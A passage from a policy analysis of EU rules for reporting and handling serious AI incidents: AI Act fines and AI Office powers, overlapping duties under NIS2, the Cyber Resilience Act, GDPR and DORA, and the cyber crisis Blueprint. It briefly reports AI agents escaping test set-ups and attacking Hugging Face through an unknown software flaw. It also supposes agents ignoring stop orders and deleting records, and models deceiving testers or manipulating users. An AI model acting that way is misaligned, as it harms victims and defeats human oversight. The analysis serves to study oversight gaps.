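The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine as breaching the Act, giving bad or no answers to a request for information, refusing to take a requested measure and refusing access to a model. A company could therefore be fined for how it treated the office after an incident, even if it did nothing wrong in the incident itself.

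The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes. It can also see the file at this stage, including every document the findings mention. Only outside lawyers and technical experts can see the unredacted versions, so the provider's own engineers cannot check all the evidence. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*.

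A fine will probably take more than a year. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If a provider missed a September 2026 deadline for a report, that period would end in September 2031, or later if the failure counts as a breach that continues until the provider reports. Each step in the Commission's investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission can therefore fine a provider long after anyone could use the information in the missed report, but fines cannot speed up the response to the incident.

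### AI systems built on the provider's own model

The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave the AI Office stronger tools for the AI systems under its exclusive competence than it has for models. These systems include those that run on a model from the same corporate group and those in very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions in both cases.

For these systems, the office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products comply with EU law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. It can carry out remote or on-site inspections, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, and interview people during an inspection, according to Mondaq. It can also ask for information by letter or by formal decision. A company is free not to answer a letter, but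 it faces a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*, the office can impose periodic penalty payments on a company that will not submit to an investigation, and these grow for as long as the company resists. For models, Article 101 provides only for fines. The procedural regulation mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits but does not create them.

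Under Article 75c, the office must send preliminary findings and explain which measures it is considering before it decides that a company has broken the rules. Companies can also offer commitments, which the office can make binding.

The new powers are useful when an incident involves a product. Suppose a company's chatbot manipulates vulnerable users, and one of them dies. The office could request the model's safety documents under Article 91 and inspect the company's EU premises to see how it designed the chatbot. But the inspection has to concern the rules for AI systems, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, so the office cannot use it to enforce the model provider's duty to report.

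These powers would probably not have helped with the test escapes of 2026. The agents ran in internal test set-ups that nobody had placed on the market, so it is doubtful that they were systems under the office's supervision.

### What the office cannot do during an incident

Article 55 of the AI Act does not require the AI Office to acknowledge a report, assess it or reply. For high-risk systems, by contrast, Article 73 requires a market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification. Under NIS2, national authorities should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible. The Act sets no such deadline for reports about general-purpose models, even though incidents involving them could affect the whole EU.

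The AI Act does not require the AI Office to have staff working at night or at weekends, and the Commission has not publicly described such a service. The procedural regulation treats a document as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. This rule covers evaluations and fines, not incident reports, but it is consistent with an office that works normal hours. A provider that discovers a theft on Friday evening can report it at once but may not hear back until Monday.

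**Stopping an incident in progress.** The Commission's orders go to the provider, and the measures listed in the Act concern the market. These measures work if a company is selling a dangerous model through its own servers, because withdrawing the model cuts off its users. They do little against an agent that is already inside another company's network, and nothing against a thief with a copy of the parameters. Recalling an openly released model is nearly impossible, because anyone may have downloaded it. The wording on interim measures is broad enough to cover an order to shut down an agent, but if the agent escaped from a test, the provider could argue that the Act did not apply.

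The Commission has access to general-purpose models but no express power to enter a laboratory or interview its staff. The AI Office also has few people to send. Its AI Safety unit has about 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. They also assess risk documents, prepare evaluations and read the answers to requests for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit, although other units also do some of this work.

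**Reaching a provider outside the EU.** The office can send its request to the provider's representative in the EU, and fines are based on worldwide turnover. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying a US address does not put a laboratory out of reach.

She is right about the law, but a representative may be a small law firm that cannot switch off an agent at night. The office needs the phone number of an engineer or executive who can, and no rule requires the provider to supply it. Enforcement against American companies also carries political risk. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under the Digital Markets Act. If a provider has no assets in the EU, the office's main remaining threat is to exclude its model from the EU market.

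### Should a regulator handle emergencies?

One could defend this arrangement. A regulator has to gather evidence and hear the company before taking decisions that will stand up in court, while emergency responders act on incomplete information and correct their mistakes as they go. The EU already has responders for cyberattacks, and asking a small office to duplicate their work would take staff away from supervision that might prevent the next incident.

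The AI Office also has a conflict of interest, because it both receives the provider's account of what went wrong and decides whether to take action against the provider for it. A company's engineers will speak less freely to an official who can fine them. Partly for this reason, EU law keeps aviation accident investigators independent of the authorities that regulate airlines.

The Commission's practice is close to this view. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission has relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects to use formal powers when voluntary compliance falls short. Providers may well report incidents earlier to an office they know as a partner in these talks.

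The argument is convincing on who should lead the response, but the responders would still need the AI Office. Under the AI Act, only the Commission can compel a model provider to answer, and its officials may be the only public officials who have read the provider's risk documents. If a model helps someone make a poison, doctors and police will deal with the victims and the suspect, but they will not know whether the model gives the same instructions to everyone who asks or whether the provider has stopped it from doing so.

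The office may therefore need someone to read each report on the day it arrives, call the provider and tell the right authorities, even if it leaves emergencies to others. This would not take a large crisis team. If 20 people from the safety unit shared the work in weekly shifts, each would be on call about once every five months. The AI Act neither requires nor forbids such a rota, so whether to set one up depends on the Commission's management, budget and staff rules.

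## Other reports the same event may require

The reporting duty in Article 55 applies only to the model's provider. Organisations harmed by an AI incident have their own reporting duties under EU laws on cybersecurity, data protection and finance, and some of their reports go to the national CSIRTs. A single event can therefore lead different organisations to file a dozen reports, only one of which goes to the AI Office.

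| Law | Who reports | To whom | First deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | The national CSIRT or, in some countries, another competent authority | 24 hours after becoming aware | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others |
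| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | A national CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform | 24 hours after becoming aware | A malicious actor exploits a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affects its security |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation that controls the personal data | The national data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
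| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Their financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | A major incident in the firm's computer systems |

These first deadlines run in hours, while the Code of Practice allows between two and 15 days.

### NIS2

Article 23 of NIS2 requires an organisation to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, indicating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces of the attacker. The final report is due within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on at that point, the organisation sends a progress report instead,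 and the final report within a month after the incident has been dealt with.

The NIS2 directive applies to entities of the types listed in its two annexes, generally if they are medium-sized or larger, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke. AI developers are not a listed type, but NIS2 covers some of them because of their other business. Google, Microsoft and Amazon provide cloud services, which are listed.

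It is less clear whether NIS2 covers a company that only sells access to its own model. The directive defines cloud computing as on-demand administration of, and remote access to, a pool of shared computing resources. A customer who sends a question to a model uses such a pool but hardly administers it. The annexes also list organisations whose main goal is applied research for commercial use, but a laboratory could argue that its main goal is selling products. National authorities may well disagree on both points.

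Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets out when an incident at a cloud provider is significant under NIS2. One criterion is the theft of trade secrets, which would cover stolen model parameters much more clearly than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does. The provider could still object that NIS2 concerns incidents affecting the services it offers, and that a theft from its research laboratory did not affect its cloud business.

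Article 30 of NIS2 lets any organisation, including those outside the directive's scope, voluntarily notify a CSIRT of significant incidents, threats and near misses. A voluntary report creates no new duties for the sender. OpenAI could have used this route for the Hugging Face attack and even for the RubyGems episode, whatever the AI Act required.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning software and devices that connect to a network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale.

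Manufacturers must report flaws in their products that someone is exploiting, and severe incidents that have affected a product's security. Both require an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer files once, on a platform run by ENISA, and the report reaches both ENISA and the CSIRT responsible for that manufacturer.

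This law covers model providers as makers of software. A chat application for phones or a coding tool that developers install is a product with digital elements. The remote servers it needs to work also count if the manufacturer designed them, and that arguably includes the model running on them. The law generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website. It is unclear whether a downloadable model counts as software, because the law defines software as computer code and a model's parameters are numbers.

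The law may also apply to companies whose software an AI agent attacks. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a software utility on their way to attacking Hugging Face. If this had happened after 11 September, the utility's manufacturer might have had to report it within 24 hours of learning of the attack. This is uncertain because the law's definition requires a "malicious actor", and its preamble excludes flaws found in good-faith security testing. OpenAI was testing in good faith, but Hugging Face had not agreed to an attack. A manufacturer with 24 hours to decide will usually not know whose agent it was, so it has good reason to report.

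### Personal data and finance

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use the personal data, to report a breach to the data protection authority. When a provider's model attacks another company, the controller is normally that company or its customers, not the provider. The provider is, however, a controller for much of what people type into its consumer chatbot. If a breach affects data it handles for a business customer, it must alert the customer without undue delay, and the customer then notifies the authority.

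The theft of a model's parameters might also be a personal data breach if someone could extract people's data from the model, even if the thief took no customer records. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national data protection authorities, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

DORA binds financial firms but not the AI companies that supply them, so if a bank's AI agent caused a major outage, the bank, but not the model's provider, would have to report it under DORA.

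### Who learns what

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malicious software that enters through an unknown flaw in a remote-access program and shuts down hospitals in five countries. The five hospital operators must each send an early warning under NIS2. They must also each send a data breach notice, because losing access to patient records can be a breach even if nobody copies them. The maker of the remote-access program must report the flaw. The model's provider must report to the AI Office if the attack caused a listed harm, such as a patient's death. That makes up to twelve initial reports from seven organisations.

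The CSIRTs would probably receive the hospitals' early warnings within a day. The provider's report would come later, if at all, because its deadline starts only when it learns that its model was involved. NIS2 does not require early warnings to mention AI, and hospitals would rarely know that a model had written the code. Even Hugging Face, whose business is AI models, could not tell whose model had attacked it. The responders may therefore know about the damage but lack the AI Office's information about its cause.

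If a model's parameters are stolen, one company may have to file all the reports. In the example of a theft discovered on 1 March 2027, a provider covered by NIS2 would have to send its CSIRT an early warning by 2 March and a notification by 4 March. Any data breach notice would also be due by 4 March. The AI Office's deadline under the Code comes last, on 6 March. A provider that had already written to a CSIRT about the theft would struggle to explain why it needed longer to tell the AI Office.

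### The proposed EU portal

Companies have complained for years about having to report one event several times. *Digital Omnibus package*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes parallel channels that require similar but not identical information, with different timelines and templates.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a single EU portal, run by ENISA, as part of the Digital Omnibus. This is a separate proposal from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act, although both belong to the same package. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, the portal would take reports under five laws:

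- NIS2
- the GDPR
- DORA
- the eIDAS Regulation, on electronic identification and trust services
- the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, on protecting essential services against all kinds of disruption

A company could meet several duties with one submission, and each authority would see only what the law entitles it to see. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the proposal leaves NIS2's definition of a significant incident unchanged. ENISA would normally have had no access to the reports, so the central portal would not have given it an overview of incidents across Europe.

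France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in a joint paper. According to Agenda Digitale's *Cyber, Europa divisa*, they argued that national systems already work, so an extra EU layer could add to the number of interfaces. They also argued that most of the organisations that must report operate mainly in one country, and that a central store of information about weaknesses in all 27 states would be a target for attackers.

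The second objection is convincing for a regional hospital but less so for a multinational company. CENTR, an association of domain name registries that opposes the portal, argues that even a multinational typically answers to one member state, because supervision under these laws mostly depends on where a company is established. The security objection is harder to reconcile with the Cyber Resilience Act, under which the same governments accepted an ENISA platform for reports of flaws that attackers are already using.

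The governments' alternative, in a Council of the EU working paper, was a public website explaining when, where and how to report. Member states would still receive reports directly. More than a dozen countries backed a compromise along these lines in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

### The Council's position of 21 October 2026

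The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that each member state would set up a national entry point in place of the single EU portal, and that an EU-level information point would support them.

Under the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, ENISA would run the information point, which would direct companies to the right national entry point but could not receive or store reports. A national entry point could be a website or a hub that connects existing systems. Member states would "endeavour" to make their entry points work with one another, and each would keep control over what it shares across borders. The October text may differ in detail.

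This design could help cyber responders within a country. Under the draft, notifications would reach all the competent authorities and CSIRTs, so a hospital's single submission could inform both the CSIRT and the data protection authority. It would help less with an attack on five countries, because sharing between national entry points would remain largely voluntary.

The Council also wants organisations to notify the authority only of data breaches likely to create a high risk for people, and to give them 96 hours instead of 72 to do so, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary. A breach on the scale of Hugging Face's, which involved a limited set of internal datasets, might then go unreported under the GDPR.

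### Whether either version would carry Article 55 reports

Neither the Commission's version nor the Council's appears to cover reports to the AI Office. The Commission's proposal and the Council's June draft name the same five laws, and the AI Act is not one of them. The June draft also limits the national entry points to laws that provide for their use, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not. Accounts of the October position mention no change on this point.

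In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (February 2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for a wider portal, a "genuinely single entry point" that includes the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

The Commission's portal would have been easier to extend in this way, since the AI Office and ENISA both work at EU level. Under the Council's model, a provider would have to send its report through a national system to reach an EU office that it can already contact directly. Providers would gain little from a shared portal, because Article 55 already has one main recipient. CSIRTs would benefit, but only if the law also let them see the report, which would otherwise stay with the AI Office.

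### State of the negotiations

The Council had expected to agree a position in June but took longer after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article by the Czech trade association AAVIT.

Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can start once Parliament has adopted its own position. It had not done so when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* covered the October agreement. Two committees, one on industry, research and energy and the other on civil liberties, share responsibility for the file, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In its *Data Privacy Ranking*, the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS counts more than 1,000 amendments that members have tabled to the data protection part alone.

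In March, EU heads of state and government asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026. That now looks very unlikely for this package. The June draft also gives ENISA 18 months after the law enters into force to develop software that member states may use for their entry points. If the law entered into force in early 2027, the software would be due in the second half of 2028, and organisations would continue to report through the separate channels until then.

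## Bringing an AI incident into the EU cyber crisis plan

An incident report stays at the AI Office unless somebody there passes it on. If a model has attacked computers, the obvious recipients are the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe, which work together under the Cyber Blueprint. The Blueprint is set out in the Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* of 6 June 2025. It replaces a 2017 Commission recommendation and keeps its division into technical, operational and political levels. The older plan was out of date because the EU had since adopted NIS2 and the Cyber Solidarity Act, which set up the EU Cybersecurity Reserve.

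The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint* (2025) describes the Blueprint as "a non-binding instrument", so governments and EU bodies can depart from it without breaking the law. Some of its steps are still mandatory because they repeat duties from binding laws. NIS2, for example, requires each member state to have a national plan for large-scale cybersecurity incidents. But much of the everyday information exchange within the two networks is voluntary.

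### From detection to the Council

Suppose again that malicious software shuts down hospitals in five countries. Under the Blueprint, the response would run as follows.

1. **Detection.** The hospitals report to their national CSIRTs or, in some countries, to another authority. Cross-Border Cyber Hubs, in which monitoring centres from at least three countries pool data on threats, may also notice the attack. A hub that learns of a potential large-scale incident must inform the national authorities and the Commission through the two networks. The Blueprint asks everyone else involved to contribute such information too.
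2. **Sharing at technical level.** The CSIRTs help the hospitals and exchange samples of the malicious code to find the cause and a fix. They also stay in contact with Europol, the EU's police agency. The network combines the national reports into one overview and gives it to EU-CyCLONe.
3. **Raising the incident to EU-CyCLONe.** The CSIRTs network advises EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident is, or could become, large-scale. EU-CyCLONe does not have to wait for this advice, because each network decides for itself whether to activate. It then assesses the consequences and proposes ways to limit the damage.
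4. **Preparing a political decision.** EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council, which can also ask the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief for briefings. The ministers may decide on joint measures, including a diplomatic response. The Council presidency can open a web page for sharing information about a possible crisis, even before it decides whether to activate the IPCR.

The Blueprint sets no deadline for the CSIRTs network's advice or for EU-CyCLONe's decision to activate. ENISA and the Commission support the procedure throughout, but neither directs it, because the member states are mainly responsible for responding.

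| Stage | ENISA | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Receives reports of significant cross-border incidents, exploited flaws and incidents affecting digital products | Receives information from the hubs through the networks |
| Technical | Acts as secretariat of the CSIRTs network and helps combine national reports | Observes the CSIRTs network |
| Operational | Acts as secretariat of EU-CyCLONe and advises on whether further action is necessary | Takes part in EU-CyCLONe and connects it with crisis mechanisms in other sectors |
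| Political | Helps information flow up from the other levels | Briefs the Council and helps write the situation reports for the IPCR |

Member states can also ask for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which offers the services of trusted private security companies. The Blueprint sets a target of deploying these services within 24 hours of a request. CERT-EU makes requests on behalf of the EU institutions. The Commission has overall responsibility for the Reserve and can entrust ENISA with running it.

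The Reserve's specialists could clean the hospitals' computers and help restore their records. They would be less useful against an AI agent running on its provider's servers, because only the provider could switch it off.

### Which AI events are large-scale incidents

NIS2 defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that either causes more disruption than a member state can handle or has a significant impact on at least two member states. The Blueprint uses the same definition.

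The event must also be an "incident", meaning that it compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that people reach through computer networks. A large-scale incident becomes a *cyber crisis* if it stops the EU's internal market from working properly or seriously threatens public security and safety in several countries.

Neither text defines "significant" impact. EU-CyCLONe has until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale, which should reflect the effect on services, the number and importance of the affected organisations, and the financial, reputational and political damage. Until then, national authorities have to judge each case without one.

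An agent that breaks into companies in several countries clearly causes an incident, because it compromises the confidentiality of their data. The definition covers attacks by people or programs, intended or not. It has no exemption for product testing, so the dispute about whether the AI Act covers test escapes does not matter here.

The incident's scale is harder to judge. The attack on Hugging Face probably did too little damage to count as large-scale, even though the company has users all over Europe. If the same agents had stopped salary payments in three member states for several days, the incident would very likely have met the threshold. Intrusions at ten small firms in ten countries would be a borderline case, because they would affect many countries but might not interrupt any service the public depends on.

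**The theft of a model's parameters** (its weights) is also an incident, because it compromises the confidentiality of stored data. It is unlikely to be a large-scale incident, because no service stops and, if the provider is American, there may be no immediate impact on any member state.

The definition covers only the impact that an incident has, so the possibility that the thief might later use the model to attack hospitals does not count. NIS2 does count potential harm when it defines a merely "significant" incident, so leaving it out of the definition of a large-scale incident looks deliberate.

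The Blueprint's instruction to look out for "potential" large-scale incidents most naturally covers incidents that could themselves grow, although it gives some support to a wider reading. A stolen model would cause mass disruption only through a new attack. The CSIRTs do not need to resolve this question, because they also exchange information about threats and risks, and a stolen model with strong hacking skills is clearly a threat. EU-CyCLONe would have less reason to act until someone used the model.

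**A model that acts outside its developer's control without breaching any network** may cause an incident, depending on what it does. Suppose a hospital group gives an agent access to its patient records, and the agent ignores an instruction to stop and deletes them. This is an incident because the data is no longer available, even though nobody broke in. If the group runs hospitals in two countries, it could be a large-scale incident.

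By contrast, a model that deceives its testers or manipulates its users compromises no data and interrupts no service, so the event would fall outside the definition however alarming it was. The takeover of the German wiki is a borderline case, because some of the agents tried to exploit the site's security flaws. The CSIRTs exchange information about near misses, so they could have discussed those attempts without deciding whether anything had been compromised.

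### The AI Office's absence from the Blueprint

The Blueprint's text does not mention artificial intelligence, the AI Act or the AI Office. Its annexes list the EU bodies involved in a cyber crisis and the relevant laws, but not the AI Office or the AI Act. The AI Act had been in force for ten months when the Council adopted the Blueprint, but the duty to report serious incidents did not yet apply.

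A table in the annexes lists the EU's crisis mechanisms for each sector covered by NIS2. It includes about a dozen for health, such as alert systems for infectious diseases and chemical incidents, but none for digital infrastructure, digital providers or research, the sectors closest to AI development.

The omission does not exclude AI incidents. The Council of the EU states that the framework applies to incidents in any sector, and an AI agent's attack on a company is a cybersecurity incident whether or not the framework mentions AI. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it can act wherever the Blueprint gives the Commission a role.

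The Blueprint does not give the Commission a clear task in detecting incidents. An overview in the annexes shows no role for it at that stage, though the overview is incomplete, since it also shows none for ENISA, which receives several kinds of incident reports. But no other passage makes anyone at the AI Office responsible for telling the cyber networks what a model provider has reported. The closest the text comes is a general request that all actors contribute information, and an official who has never worked with the Blueprint might not realise that this applies to them.

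### Routes from the AI Office to the cyber networks

The shortest route is through the Commission. It is a full member of EU-CyCLONe when a potential or ongoing large-scale incident is likely to have a significant impact on services covered by NIS2, and an observer otherwise. It is always an observer in the CSIRTs network. The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, which also handles cybersecurity policy, so information about an incident may only have to pass between colleagues in the same department.

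The Commission also has an internal alert system, ARGUS, for exchanging information on emerging crises that affect several sectors. An AI Office official could use either channel, but neither the AI Act nor the Blueprint directs them to do so or sets a deadline.

The Commission's status in EU-CyCLONe would matter most if a provider reported the theft of a powerful model. The theft would probably not affect any NIS2 service yet, so the Commission would attend as an observer. An observer can warn the other participants, but the network's procedures would determine whether it could insist on a meeting.

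An AI incident could enter the plan through ENISA, which runs the secretariats of both the CSIRTs network and EU-CyCLONe and therefore knows whom to call. The Cyber Resilience Act already provides one link, under which ENISA informs EU-CyCLONe if a manufacturer's report is relevant to managing a large-scale incident. A report of a severe incident affecting a provider's chat application could reach the crisis authorities this way.

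Reports under the AI Act have no equivalent, because providers don't send them to ENISA. The AI Office can pass on a report or ask ENISA for technical advice. Doing so routinely would be sensible, particularly as ENISA has already analysed Anthropic's Mythos, but it would depend on the officials involved.

The Commission can also ask ENISA to review the causes and effects of a significant incident afterwards, if the member state concerned agrees. Such a review would come too late to help the response, but it could reveal that an AI model had caused the damage, or why the model's involvement stayed unknown for so long.

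An AI incident could enter the EU cyber crisis plan through national authorities. Article 55 requires providers to report to national competent authorities "as appropriate", but the Act does not explain when reporting to them is appropriate. An obvious case is an incident whose victims are in one country, where the national authority could help them. A cautious provider might inform that authority as well as the AI Office, while another might report only to the AI Office.

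If a country's authority for the AI Act does not also handle cybersecurity, information about an incident has to pass from that authority to the CSIRT, then to the CSIRTs network and, if the incident is serious enough, to EU-CyCLONe. Slow handling or a misunderstanding at any stage could delay it. The Blueprint recognises that a sectoral authority may be the first to hear of an incident and encourages member states to share the information.

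This route works best in countries where one agency does both jobs, or where the two agencies have agreed in advance what information to share. In other countries, a provider could save time by contacting the CSIRT directly, which NIS2 allows on a voluntary basis.

### What Article 78 permits

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover what providers report. The Commission, the national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, court proceedings and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it.

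Article 78 does not forbid officials to share a report, because under its fourth paragraph the confidentiality rules do not affect the rights and duties of the Commission and the member states to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission can therefore warn the cyber networks about an attack by a model.

But the paragraph only preserves rights and duties that exist elsewhere, so it does not require the AI Office to warn anyone. A provider's lawyer could also argue that the CSIRTs have no right to a report made under the AI Act because they do not apply that Act. The better argument is that the Commission takes part in both networks under EU law, which would be pointless if it could not tell them about threats. This supports sending a short warning much better than it supports sharing the whole report.

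In practice, officials could separate what responders need from what they do not:

- **The attack's traces** would usually be safe to share, such as the addresses the agent used and the flaw it exploited.
- **The provider's name and model** might be sensitive, but responders could need them to ask the company to stop the agent.
- **The model's inner workings**, including detailed descriptions of its safeguards, would rarely help a CSIRT and could help an attacker if they leaked.

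The cyber networks have their own ways to protect such information. The Council of the EU points to the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that tell recipients how widely they may share a message. The labels rely on trust, so they suit warnings better than trade secrets. The Commission is also due to propose a set of shared secure communication tools by the end of 2026, and the institutions and networks should agree on it by the end of 2027.

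The easiest solution is for the provider to let the AI Office forward its report, which would remove most of the objections about business secrets. The office could ask for consent when it acknowledges the report, or providers could give it in advance. A provider under attack has good reason to agree, since the CSIRTs may be able to help it. A provider whose own agents attacked someone may be less willing, because each additional reader of the report could cause it legal trouble.

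Article 78 is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of a procedure. An official with written instructions could send a warning within minutes, but one without them may want to consult the Commission's lawyers first, which could delay the warning until Monday if the incident happens at a weekend.

### The Action Plan on cybersecurity and AI

The European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The plan responds mainly to the danger that attackers will use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* summarises its nine key actions for 2026 and 2027.

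Several of these actions bring the AI and cybersecurity authorities closer together:

- The Commission plans to support an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, including their hacking skills, from 2027. It would help the AI Office with its supervision and produce early warnings of risks.
- ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a secure platform where organisations can test AI for defending computer systems.
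- ENISA should explore how to help AI providers share information about threats.
- Member states should assess how well critical infrastructure is prepared, through the group in which they cooperate on NIS2 and, where appropriate, with the AI Board.

The plan also calls for more structured sharing of information about AI-driven threats through the existing EU networks. This is the closest it comes to a link between the AI Office and the CSIRTs. Its chapters on supervising models and on preparing for AI-driven attacks contain no instruction for the AI Office to forward incident reports, no deadline for doing so and no named contact. The chapter on supervision mentions "secure reporting channels" but does not explain where a report goes after it arrives.

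The plan's promised "European Blueprint", which is easy to confuse with the Cyber Blueprint, will be guidance on how AI companies can give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking skills. It is not a crisis plan, and the European Commission says it will not create new duties for providers. The Commission planned it for the last quarter of 2026.

The AI and cybersecurity bodies already have some contact. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum, a group that advises the Commission and the AI Board, on the Action Plan and on recent incidents, according to Uuk. ENISA is a permanent member of the forum under the AI Act. However, this was only the forum's second meeting, and a body that meets so rarely cannot pass on a warning during an attack. Its members could still discuss what a permanent arrangement should look like.

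### Exercises and the missing instructions

The Blueprint provides for regular cyber exercises. The Commission was to draw up a first annual programme by June 2026 and must complete later ones by 31 March each year. The exercises should use scenarios from the EU's joint risk assessments and involve all relevant actors, particularly companies and NATO. The Blueprint also invites ENISA to use the next Cyber Europe, a large exercise held every two years, to test the plan itself with the political level taking part.

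Any of these exercises could include AI, but neither the Blueprint nor the Action Plan's chapter on preparedness requires it. An AI scenario would not be enough to test the link to the AI Office, because participants could respond well to malware written by a model without ever asking which model it was. A more useful exercise would give the AI Office a mock incident report on a Friday evening, show the CSIRTs only the damage, and measure how long the AI Office and the CSIRTs took to make contact.

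ENISA collects the lessons from exercises, and the networks should adapt their internal procedures to them if necessary. The Council can also adopt guidelines to close gaps in coordination that the exercises reveal.

The Blueprint gives EU-CyCLONe a year from publication, until about the middle of 2026, to draw detailed diagrams of who informs whom in a crisis, and asks it to update them when necessary. Another option is to add the AI Office to these diagrams, which would require no new law. This would show officials on both sides whom to contact, though it would not bind the office.

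### For and against the cyber route

The best argument for using the cyber networks is that they already exist. EU-CyCLONe keeps an up-to-date contact list of officers and executives in the national crisis authorities. Both networks have a secretariat and standing procedures, and their members rehearse together. Creating a separate crisis network for AI would take years, and the Council of the EU warns against sectoral structures that would duplicate EU-CyCLONe's work.

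The networks also suit the AI incidents of 2026, which involved other organisations' computers or websites. They can discuss an attack without first settling whether a test was exempt from the AI Act or whether an agent caused one of the harms listed in the Act. They can learn of an incident from its victim, so they depend less on what the provider chooses to disclose.

The cyber route also reaches beyond the EU. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Virkkunen warned in November that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur. Under the Blueprint, the EU's foreign policy chief should help relevant information reach partner countries and NATO. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, but it has no comparable emergency procedure.

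The main argument against the cyber route is that it could miss serious incidents that do not affect computers. If a model helped someone make a poison, or manipulated thousands of vulnerable people, no CSIRT would have a reason to notice. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint* (2025), part of the original draft of the Blueprint, says that a cyber crisis would "inevitably" have a real-world impact in one or more critical sectors. A model that evaded its developer's control, though, might have no such impact until it had become hard to stop.

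The networks also lack some of the necessary expertise. CSIRTs know how to remove an intruder from a network, but they may not know why a model behaved as it did or whether other copies will do the same. Normally, only the provider can answer those questions. CSIRTs could treat an agent like ordinary malicious software, clean the affected computers and overlook the model that is still running elsewhere.

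Responsibility is also divided, because member states lead the response to cyber incidents while the Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models. If an AI agent attacked hospitals, national governments would be in charge of limiting the damage but would need the Commission to put pressure on the model's provider. The Blueprint does not explain how to combine these roles, and a dispute about who should call the provider would delay the response.

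Given these objections, the AI Office should not rely on the cyber networks alone. It should contact them immediately about intrusions and stolen models, even if it is not sure that an incident is large-scale. For other harms, it needs different partners. The Blueprint's annexes already name some of them, such as the EU's alert system for chemical incidents, which would be far more useful than a CSIRT if a model had helped someone carry out a poisoning.

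## Bringing an AI incident to the EU's political crisis response

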